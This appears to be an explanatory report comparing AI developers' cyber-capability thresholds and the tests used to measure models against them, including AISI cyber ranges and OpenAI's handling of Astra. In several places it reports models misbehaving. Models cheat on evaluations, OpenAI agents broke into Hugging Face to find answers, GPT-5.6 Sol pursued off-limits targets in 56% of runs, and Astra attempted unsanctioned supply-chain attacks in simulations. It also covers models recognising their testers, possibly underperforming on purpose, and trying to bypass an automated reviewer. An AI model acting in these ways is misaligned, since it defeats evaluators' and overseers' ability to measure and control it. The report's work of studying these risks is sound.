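Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind in 2023, but never gave it a formal threshold for cyber. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in effect from May 2025, set fixed thresholds for weapons and the automation of AI research. A model that passed one needed stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, before release. Anthropic kept cyber operations under investigation, meaning it would study and test them but had set no skill level that required stricter safeguards.

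Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 as version 3.0 and has made several smaller updates since (Anthropic, 2026). The thresholds in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research in key fields. There is still no separate threshold for cyberattacks.

Hacking skill could matter indirectly under Anthropic's policy. The threshold for misaligned systems covers models that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely, and breaking into computers is one form of sabotage. The policy also requires regular Risk Reports on models' abilities, the threats they pose and how safeguards address those threats. Anthropic can discuss cyber risk in these reports without having a threshold for it.

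Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework sets out tiers for evaluating models against catastrophic risks, including cyber offence, weapons, sabotage and loss of control. The company's voluntary policy has no such tiers for cyber offence. Anthropic wrote the framework to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which has required large developers since January 2026 to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. It describes the voluntary policy as its view of best practice, even where that goes beyond the law.

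Anthropic's policy names no level of cyber ability at which safeguards must become stricter, which is strange for the company whose model featured in both of the best-documented misuse campaigns of 2025. The most likely explanation is that the policy covers only harms large enough to destabilise global systems. Few cyberattacks would do that, so the policy can leave most of them to other rules. The lack of a threshold doesn't mean Anthropic has no cyber safeguards.

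Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI are also among the nine developers that have adopted capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the AI evaluation organisation METR. xAI's policy relies heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most of the others. A score is easier to check than a phrase like "reasonably hardened", and leaves a company less room to argue over the result. But it also ties the threshold to a particular test, which may become too easy or measure the wrong thing.

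OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly inspired the five conditions a risk must meet before OpenAI tracks it closely. There must be a plausible route to the harm, OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant ability, and the harm must be severe, newly possible because of AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

### The thresholds compared

| Threshold | Who is helped | How hardened the target is | Autonomy needed | How harm is measured |
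|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Not specified | "Reasonably hardened" for whole operations; not specified for finding and exploiting flaws | The model automates operations, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, Critical | Anyone with a broad goal | Hardened; for zero-days, "many" critical systems | No human intervention for exploits; only a broad goal for new strategies | Same as High |
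| OpenAI, governance Tier 2 | Small organisations | Same as High | Same as High | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident |
| OpenAI, governance Tier 3 | Anyone with a broad goal | Same as Critical | Same as Critical | Same as Tier 2 |
| Google, Cyber uplift level 1 | Not specified | Not specified | None, if the model helps people enough | Extra expected harm at a "severe" scale, with no figure |
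| Anthropic, policy version 3.4 | No cyber threshold | No cyber threshold | No cyber threshold | Catastrophe in the plain sense of the word |

The biggest difference is in the autonomy column. OpenAI's thresholds depend on how much the model can do by itself, while Google's depends on what people can do with the model's help. A model could therefore cross either company's threshold first, and "Critical" at one company can't be ranked above or below "level 1" at another.

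### One model, measured against each threshold

A hypothetical model finds unknown flaws in up-to-date business software and turns some of them into working exploits. Given a target, it can get through the ordinary defences of a medium-sized company in three attempts out of ten. It combines only known techniques. It has broken into one of the most heavily protected systems once and failed against the rest. About once per operation, it gets stuck and a person has to put it back on track.

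This model almost certainly meets OpenAI's threshold for High, because it automates the discovery and exploitation of flaws, and flaws in widely used business software are surely relevant to real operations. Its attacks on whole networks are weaker grounds for the rating. A medium-sized company with ordinary defences may or may not be "reasonably hardened", and an operation that needs help partway through is arguably not automated from end to end. A 30% success rate may be enough, since OpenAI gives no minimum and attackers can often try again.

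The model is probably not Critical. One success against a heavily protected system is not "many", and familiar techniques are not a new strategy, unless combining them in an unusual way counts as new. The model also needed occasional human help, which conflicts with "without human intervention". But OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule this out. It might therefore treat this model as Critical if slightly better tools could plausibly get it past the point where it gets stuck. The decision would then depend more on how confident the testers were about the model's limits than on what it had done.

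The model would probably fall in Tier 2 of the governance framework. A small criminal group would clearly gain a lot from it, although its low success rate might mean it lacks the consistency that OpenAI mentions there.

The description is not enough to tell whether the model would reach Google's threshold. That depends on how many people would try to misuse the model, what they could have done without generative AI, how quickly maintainers would fix the flaws, and how large a loss counts as severe. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so the company would have to assess the model under the tiers in its compliance framework or in a Risk Report.

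If the model instead couldn't complete any operation alone but let a skilled attacker do in a day what used to take a month, it would be further from Critical. It would be High only if OpenAI accepts that a model can remove bottlenecks without automating either whole operations or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. Google might well decide that the model reaches its threshold, since a skilled group working thirty times as fast could cause a great deal of additional harm. The LessWrong post raised concerns about this case, which also resembles most of the known misuse from 2025, when people still directed the work.

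### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

OpenAI's levels are all capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do. A risk threshold instead limits the likelihood and size of harm. For example, it could prohibit any release that adds more than a one in 10,000 chance per year of a cyberattack that kills over 50 people.

OpenAI's harm figures are not a risk threshold on their own, because they give the size of the harm but not its likelihood. Google's wording is closer in form because it refers to expected harm, which combines size and likelihood, but it includes no numerical limit.

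The same ability can be more or less dangerous depending on the circumstances. A model that only twelve trusted testers can use poses less risk of misuse than the same model on a public website. An exploit is less useful if maintainers fix flaws within hours rather than months. Safeguards also reduce risk without reducing the underlying ability. Capability thresholds deliberately exclude safeguards, so they show how dangerous the model would be if the safeguards failed.

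Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, made the most detailed case for cyber risk thresholds in a January 2026 paper that also compared the industry's existing thresholds. They argued that the existing thresholds were fragmented and that many relied only on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios, with weak links to evidence about real attacks. The comparison above largely supports this criticism, since neither OpenAI's nor Google's wording includes an estimate of how many more attacks would succeed if a model crossed the threshold.

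One proposal is to use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of uncertain factors with arrows from each factor to the ones it influences. Each factor has a table of probabilities that depend on the factors pointing to it. When analysts get new evidence about one factor, they use the rules of probability to update the others. This lets them combine different kinds of evidence, such as test results, incident reports and expert opinion, and show how uncertain they are.

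Jackson and colleagues demonstrated the approach on AI-assisted phishing, in which attackers use deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. They broke general observations about the threat into measurable variables, then combined these to estimate how AI changes attackers' actions and the results.

A much smaller network with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model makes phishing far more effective. It runs a trial that gives a positive result 80% of the time if this is true and 20% of the time if it is false. The result is positive. The chance that the model makes phishing far more effective is now

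(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63.

Suppose also that the yearly chance of a campaign with very large losses is 10% if the model has this effect and 2% if it does not. The estimated risk was 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4% before the trial and about 7.1% after it. If the developer had set its limit at 5%, the trial result would have put the model over it.

The developer then adds a filter that cuts the 10% to 5%. The overall risk falls to about 3.9%, which puts the model back under the limit. A capability threshold could not reflect this improvement, because the model's ability has not changed.

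The main weakness of this method is that its result depends on the risk from an effective model, which nobody can measure before release. In the same example, had the developer put that risk at 6% instead of 10%, the estimate after the trial would have been about 4.5%, and the model would have needed no filter. An analyst who wants a particular answer could get it by adjusting a few inputs, each of which would look reasonable on its own. Publishing the network would help, because critics could then see which number they disagreed with.

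Phishing is also one of the easier cases because it is common, and there are plenty of records for estimating how often people fall for it. The phishing study illustrates the method but does not establish that it would work for attacks that are rare or have never happened. For a model that invents new ways into hardened systems, most of the tables would have to come from expert judgement, which developers already rely on.

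### Why developers still use capability triggers

That lack of data is probably the best argument for the simpler approach. OpenAI notes that past deployments are a good guide to existing risks, but that new risks may require significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred. A test can show that a model can build a certain kind of exploit, but not how often someone will use that exploit to shut down a power grid.

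Capability triggers also save work. Google considers a model acceptable if it reaches none of the thresholds, because such a model should not have the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. The company therefore doesn't have to estimate how many attackers there are or what they want. OpenAI says it releases models so often that it needs evaluations it can repeat at scale, with slower, deeper studies from time to time. A full risk model for each release would be hard to produce at that pace.

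A fixed trigger can also push a company to prepare. Anthropic (2026) says its original policy made safeguards a requirement for launching new models, and that this led the company to develop better classifiers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. A probability that moves a little with each new piece of evidence might not have created the same pressure.

But Anthropic also found that thresholds set in advance were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company couldn't tell whether they had crossed it. In biology, the clearest example, models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that it was high. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that stronger models were available before the results came in. Anthropic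 applied the stricter safeguards anyway, as OpenAI later did with Astra, but concluded that its uncertainty had made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.

A risk threshold would not have solved this problem, because the estimate would have relied on the same inconclusive tests. But it would have let Anthropic say, for example, "60% likely" instead of the yes or no that a capability threshold required.

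In practice, OpenAI and Google consider both ability and risk. They use ability to decide when a model needs closer attention, then judge the remaining risk when they decide whether to release it. At that point, OpenAI considers the scale and probability of harm, and Google considers how well its safeguards work and how widely it plans to release the model. Google describes an acceptable risk only in words, and OpenAI's test in the Preparedness Framework is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The Berkeley criticism therefore applies most strongly to the release decision, where the companies already weigh probabilities but have not published a limit that anyone could hold them to.

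## How do testers find out whether a model has reached that level?

Testers combine benchmark tasks, attacks on simulated networks, expert-led work on real software, and tests by outside bodies. No existing test has a pass mark that corresponds to "many hardened real-world critical systems", so the developer's experts have to judge whether the combined results fit that description. Testers usually switch off the model's cyber safeguards first because capability thresholds don't take safeguards into account.

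### Benchmark tasks

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that a computer can mark. Many cyber benchmarks consist of capture-the-flag exercises, most of them smaller than the ones that went wrong at Irregular. Each exercise tests a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a web application. The exercises are easy to repeat, so developers can run them on every new model. Anthropic started in February 2025 with 40 exercises from a benchmark called Cybench, and has since added others.

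The UK's AISI has a set of 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, AISI reported a 73% success rate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, a comparison soon afterwards put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 71.4% and Mythos Preview at 68.6%. The two figures for Mythos Preview differ by 4.4 points, more than the 2.8 points between the models, so the order means little. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes to finish one task that AISI thought might take a human expert about 12 hours.

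AISI also tracks progress by estimating how long each task would take an expert, then finding the length of task that a model completes with a given reliability. In February 2026, it estimated that this length, at 80% reliability, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. A trend like this can warn a developer that a threshold is approaching, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 soon did better than AISI's trend predicted.

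Testers still have to translate scores into the terms of a threshold, which is especially hard for Google's threshold because it is based on uplift. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a cost-based method. Google studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years. For each one, it asked one or two specialists what each stage had cost the attackers, and estimated how much of that stage AI could automate. Google then uses benchmark results to help estimate how much cheaper a model would make such an attack. This is more informative than a benchmark score alone, but it depends heavily on the guesses of very few people.

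### Cyber ranges

Real attacks require dozens of steps in the right order, and a model that can do each step separately may still fail to complete the sequence. Testers use cyber ranges to check whether it can. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, ending in full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 then finished the range in 2 of 10 attempts. In later AISI tests, GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, and a version of Mythos Preview saved later in its development finished it in 6 of 10. That version also finished "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had finished, in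 3 of 10 attempts. A developer that tests only the first version of a model could miss a change like this. Google repeats its tests when a later version shows meaningful new abilities.

These results overturned the view that agents could not keep track of a long attack. They did not show that a model could break into a hardened target, because both networks were small and undefended, and the model started with a foothold inside. Outside researchers have also built ranges, including *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab that lets other groups repeat the tests. Frontier systems completed some of its tasks, including some that involved moving through networks like those of real companies.

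### Why 3 out of 10 does not beat 2 out of 10

Mythos Preview's 3 successes and GPT-5.5's 2 invite a ranking, but ten runs are too few to support one. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit a result reasonably well. One common formula, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed success rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

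For Mythos Preview, p is 0.3 and n is 10, so the interval is

(0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11% to 60%.

For GPT-5.5, p is 0.2 and the interval is

(0.392 ± 0.314) / 1.384, or about 6% to 51%.

The two intervals overlap almost completely. If both models had a true success rate of 25%, they would still get different scores in about four out of five such comparisons. Reliably detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 20% would take roughly 290 runs of each model, which would be slow and expensive for an attack of this length.

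Even the newer checkpoint's 6 out of 10 has an interval of about 31% to 83%, which overlaps with the earlier version's. The evidence that it improved is stronger than this overlap suggests because it also finished the second range. Testers can also look at the number of steps completed, since a model that fails at step 31 has shown far more ability than one that fails at step 5, but a pass rate counts both as failures.

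### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed its security design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weaknesses planted for the model to find.

AISI tested three OpenAI models: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra (previously called Astra) and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The models started with a network connection but no login, and AISI told them only their goal, to gain administrative control of the research systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while Sol never succeeded. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026)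 attributes the loss of GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run to an unrelated infrastructure problem.

Here, a dozen runs are enough to establish a high success rate, because 12 successes out of 12 give an interval of about 76% to 100% by the same formula. The runs were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run cost about $50.

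The test conditions favoured the models in several ways, as Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, explains:

- AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards.
- The network had automated protection software, but no security staff and nobody, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion.
- A set-up error let the models reach protected internal services earlier than AISI had intended.
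- AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The systems ran a set of security fixes from before September 2026.

Other differences from a real company may have made the attack harder. The network had no staff for an attacker to deceive and none of the old, neglected systems that real companies accumulate. It also had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on, so the result provides little evidence about attacks on those.

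Because of the set-up error, AISI did not test quite the network it had designed. The models still had to get past the remaining defences, and AISI reported that they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. The results are most relevant to the second route to that threshold, new strategies, for which OpenAI had published little evidence in September.

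### Expert-led work on real software

The Critical threshold refers to "real-world" systems, and even a well-built simulated network from AISI is not one. Experts therefore also test how far a model can get with current, widely used software.

OpenAI reported two such results for Astra. The model built an attack that escaped a hardened browser's protective isolation and ran commands on the computer itself. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control. These results are hard to dismiss as products of an unrealistic test, because nobody had planted the flaws and the maintainers did not know about them.

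But this kind of work is slow and covers few targets. Experts can't repeat the same test after the flaws are fixed, and outsiders can't check the details while the flaws remain secret. It can also be hard to separate the model's contribution from that of the experts. The Critical threshold requires the model to work "without human intervention", and OpenAI did not explain in its 1 September statement what the experts did beyond leading the assessment. If they only chose the software and checked the results, the findings fit the threshold well. If they also suggested where to look, the findings would be better evidence that the model makes a skilled person more capable.

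### Tests by outside bodies

A developer has a commercial interest in the result, so it helps to have an outside body run the tests. That body may also have different tools and notice different things.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes the most detailed outside comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Irregular used three sets of tests. FrontierCyber consists of tasks on real, current software and hardware, with no planted flaws. CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can carry out a long operation and recover from failures. The Atomic Challenges are short tasks that each test a narrower skill.

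| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 34 solved | 86 solved |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic, network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
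| Atomic, evading detection | 51% | 52% |

Astra solved about two and a half times as many FrontierCyber challenges as Sol and found several zero-days that Sol had missed, including some in widely used software and mobile devices. The difficulty labels are Irregular's predictions and may be unreliable. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so challenges that experts expect to be difficult for a person are evidently not always difficult for a model.

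Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the abilities it had observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that Astra had broken into a hardened browser and operating system. "Fully hardened" may be a stricter standard than "hardened". The browser Astra broke into in Irregular's test was also an easier target than the one in OpenAI's, because Irregular had switched off the isolation that would normally contain the attack. Alternatively, OpenAI's experts may have been better at drawing out the model's abilities.

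Both findings can be true, but Irregular's makes it harder to argue that Astra could break into "many" hardened systems, as the first route to Critical requires. Zero Energy has since strengthened the case for the second route, so there is better reason to accept the rating now than in September, although the doubt about "many" remains.

Outside tests can challenge a developer's account of how a model behaves by finding problems that the developer's own tests missed. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date. Four weeks later, AISI reported that, in simulations, the model attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The two organisations used different tests, so neither result disproves the other.

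Outside testers don't always get the final model. They tested an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google considered close enough to the released one because Google's own checks found no material change in ability. AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra also used a pre-release version.

### What can make a model look too capable

A model may do well on a test because it saw the answers during training. This could happen with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits for known flaws, because people often publish write-ups of those flaws. Astra scored 100% on it, and OpenAI was worried enough about contamination to build a second version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that version and needed much less text. It also used two undisclosed flaws, which it could hardly have memorised from published solutions.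 Memorisation might therefore explain part of the perfect score, but not all of Astra's lead.

Models can also cheat. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. If a model gets an answer by exploiting the marking system or finding a leaked solution, its score overstates the skill the test was meant to measure. Cheating may reveal a different skill, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to look for answers. Testers therefore need to read the record of what a model did as well as its score. This is a lot of work because a single run can last for days, and AISI has published software to help.

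The lack of active defenders is probably the most important reason for caution about the range results. AISI acknowledged that its earlier ranges had no defenders, defensive tools or penalties for setting off alerts. Zero Energy added automated protection but still had nobody to respond. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took more than 15 hours, long enough that a competent security team might notice an intruder.

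Irregular's results suggest that testing on undefended ranges could matter a great deal. Astra was much better than Sol at finding and exploiting flaws, but practically no better at evading detection. An undefended range therefore measures the abilities in which Astra improved most without testing evasion, where it barely improved. Irregular's evasion tasks were short, so they may not predict how well a model could hide over a whole operation.

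Some researchers have begun to add defenders to their tests. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (April 2026), AI agents protect simulated networks while other agents attack them. In some set-ups, the defenders kept the attacker from capturing any of its targets, which shows that the same attacker can look much less dangerous when it faces an active defence. The study predates Astra, so it doesn't show that today's defenders could stop today's strongest models.

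### What can make a model look less capable than it is

Results depend heavily on how many tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, testers let the model use. The Decoder reported that AISI gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones, and that the model's performance kept improving up to that limit. Older models gained little from more tokens. The Decoder later reported that GPT-4o levelled off early, while the newest models were still improving steeply beyond a million tokens.

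A low token limit can hide the abilities that matter for a threshold. AISI based its 4.7-month doubling time on a limit of 2.5 million tokens, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy range used 73.1 million, about 29 times as many. Under the lower limit, the model would almost certainly have run out of tokens long before it finished, and the range might have been reported as unsolved. The median run cost only $168, which a real attacker could easily afford.

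Results also depend on the software that testers connect to a model, which lets it run commands, keep notes and divide up its work. AISI thinks that better software, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could each improve on the Zero Energy results. It did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, so its test gives only indirect evidence about Google's threshold.

A model might also recognise a test and hold back. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarises two years of testing to late 2025, said that models could sometimes underperform on purpose when testers told them to, but that AISI had not seen any do so spontaneously. In April 2026, however, AISI found that an agent in an isolated test environment could, despite countermeasures, identify AISI by name, infer who one of the human operators was and piece together some of the institute's research activities.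 A model that knows it is being tested could deliberately underperform, though knowing does not mean that it will.

Strong models can also solve nearly all of a test, and testers then learn little from it about how much more the models can do. In early 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash had solved only one of the 12 hardest challenges in Google's benchmark. By that November, Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of 12 on what appears to be the same set, but it did not complete any of Google's 13 new challenges from start to finish. Google also retired its other cyber tests because they added little information.

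AISI had the same problem with Zero Energy. It worked on the range for five months, but two models beat it in every completed run the first time AISI tested them. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". AISI now has to build a harder one while the models continue to improve.

Making tests safer can make them less realistic. After the July test in which agents misused their internet access, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most testing in late September with tighter control of internet access and live monitoring. These changes were necessary, but a model that can't freely use the internet may do worse in a test than it would when used by a criminal.

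### Acting when a level cannot be ruled out

Because a test can underestimate a model, failure is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that a model fails ten runs in a row. The highest true success rate, p, that would still produce this result 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.26.

A model that succeeds about a quarter of the time could therefore fail all ten attempts. An attacker who made ten independent attempts with such a model would have a 95% chance of at least one success. This calculation also assumes that the model had enough tokens and good tools during the test, and that it performed as well as it could.

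The main reason for acting before the evidence is conclusive is that a dangerous model could otherwise remain under weaker controls while testing continues. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, it relied on test results from the previous few days and expert opinion. It tightened controls on the model immediately and carried on testing. Had it waited for its firm conclusion in September, a model with Critical abilities would have spent those weeks in development under weaker controls.

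Google has a similar rule. The company allows a safety margin because its tests and its understanding of the threats are limited. If it still can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it applies safeguards as though the model had.

A developer that suspects a model is dangerous can take precautions first and settle the question later. Google at first could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but further analysis showed that it had not. In Astra's case, further testing confirmed the suspicion.

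A false alarm can still do harm. Defenders may lose access to a useful model, and the public may stop taking warnings seriously if nothing happens. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes sceptics of the warnings about Mythos Preview, who noted that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks but did not lead to a catastrophe when it launched. This is a good reason not to treat a benchmark score as a forecast of harm. It is much weaker evidence that the models lacked dangerous abilities, because GPT-5.5 had safeguards when it was released, and attackers need time to learn what a new model can do.

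The rule also leaves the developer much discretion, because neither OpenAI nor Google has published how strong the evidence must be to rule out a level. Gemini 3 Pro, with its mixed scores on the old and new challenges, reached Google's alert threshold for cyber. Google decided that the model had not reached the critical level, but kept its cyber safeguards in place as a precaution. That was a reasonable reading of the results, but a more cautious company could have concluded from the same scores that it could not be sure.

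## What must a developer do once a threshold is reached?

Under OpenAI's rules, a model that reaches the High threshold for cybersecurity needs safeguards before release, and a model that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Google and Anthropic also promise stricter measures for more dangerous models, but the triggers differ, as do the people who decide. OpenAI first had to apply its rule for Critical models in August 2026, when it suspected that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI stopped some of the work for weeks, strengthened its safeguards, and released Astra 27 days after the first warning.

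### OpenAI's written rules

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI has three duties when a model is rated High in cybersecurity. During development, it has to secure the model and the systems around it, for example by limiting which staff have access and having outsiders audit its security. Before release, it needs safeguards against misuse. Before large-scale use by its own staff, it needs safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals or uses methods that its developer did not intend. The LessWrong critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that cybersecurity is the only category in which a rating clearly triggers this last duty.

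OpenAI lists five arguments a team can use to show that a misaligned model will not cause severe harm:

- The model can't carry out harmful tasks on its own.
- It applies human values even in situations it has not met before.
- It follows instructions, and those instructions rule out severe harm.
- People and other AI systems reliably detect and stop harmful actions.
- It lacks the access or permissions it would need to cause the harm.

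One of these can be enough for a given route to harm. The first can hardly apply to a Critical model, because the ability to work with little or no human help is part of the criteria for that rating. OpenAI therefore has to show that such a model behaves well, or that something will stop it if it doesn't.

For a Critical model, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified the safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Development can then continue if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical rating therefore does not ban release, and OpenAI writes the standard itself.

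Before a release, staff write a Capabilities Report on what the model can do. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, uses it to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold. A Safeguards Report then lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or recommend stronger safeguards or different release conditions.

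But the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision. That person can accept the remaining risk and can act without the group's advice. The company's leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

### How Google's and Anthropic's steps differ

Developers other than OpenAI also have rules about halting. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies it compared set conditions for stopping both development and release if a developer's safeguards are not good enough.

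Under its 2025 framework, Google starts preparing before a model reaches the critical level. Once a model reaches an alert threshold, bodies such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan. This probably involves more people in the decision than OpenAI's process does, though the bodies are all internal. Google has only one critical level for cyber, so its duties don't increase again as OpenAI's do between High and Critical.

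Anthropic's 2025 policy sent high-risk cases to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of its directors. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Anthropic had also agreed to pause development if it discovered certain abilities, but softened that language in February 2026, the month it rewrote its policy. The policy has no cyber threshold, so it doesn't set a level of hacking ability at which the company must stop.

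In August, Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). The following month, after rerunning incidents from its own testing, Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless about possible harm. This conclusion makes the August statement less reassuring but doesn't contradict it, because those models had run without some of the usual safeguards.

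### From the warning to the release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. It halted any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. The new measures included isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, stronger protection against theft of the model's parameters, and monitoring whenever Astra worked as an agent, including in training and tests. OpenAI also said it would ask government agencies and AI safety organisations to test the model, and would recommend security measures to outside testers. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

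On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this form of training, a model learns from repeated attempts and feedback. Fortune (2026) reported that the pause was the company's first in any part of AI development over safety concerns.

The cause of the pause isn't entirely clear. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but its 1 September statement said that the pause followed the Hugging Face intrusion and served to strengthen its training systems. OpenAI did not give exact dates, so the pause may have started before the Astra warning. If the intrusion was the main cause, the pause is weak evidence that a capability threshold alone can make a company pause.

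Other work stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI said on 18 August that many Astra workloads remained paused until staff could move them to more secure environments, and that safety and alignment work would move first. It was also holding its largest planned reinforcement learning run until it had more evidence that the safeguards worked and that the models were behaving well. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, under new safety and security requirements, but was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September. That day it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, and on 3 September it released the model.

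OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference (running a model, as opposed to updating it) that it covers. A test that needs 1,000 hours of computing time to run the model would therefore need about 200 more for monitoring. Monitoring would take a smaller share of OpenAI's total computing power, which is also used for updating models and for inference that the company does not monitor. The amount also varies a lot between workloads. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company would not pass the cost directly to customers.

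OpenAI said the new security standards had required substantial engineering work and had caused "great cost and delays" to its frontier research, but it gave no figures.

### How Astra itself behaved

OpenAI's case for release depended partly on Astra's conduct. The best-known evidence is the test based on the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol pursued off-limits targets in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. The test used the hardest tasks in the benchmark from the real incident, including some that may have been impossible, which gave the models a reason to cheat. Astra still solved some of them legitimately, so it did not avoid the targets simply by giving up.

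The true rate could be above zero even though the score was zero, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of runs. A model with a true rate of about 3% would still have a 5% chance of making no attempts in 100 independent runs. With 1,000 runs, a model with a true rate of about 0.3% would have the same chance. Either rate would be a huge improvement on 56%, but even 0.3% could matter for a model that works on such tasks many thousands of times.

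In another test, OpenAI checked what the model did after an automated reviewer blocked an action during ordinary office work. The model could stop, look for a safer alternative, try much the same thing again or try to bypass the reviewer. OpenAI counted the last two as failures and reported that Astra never tried to bypass the reviewer.

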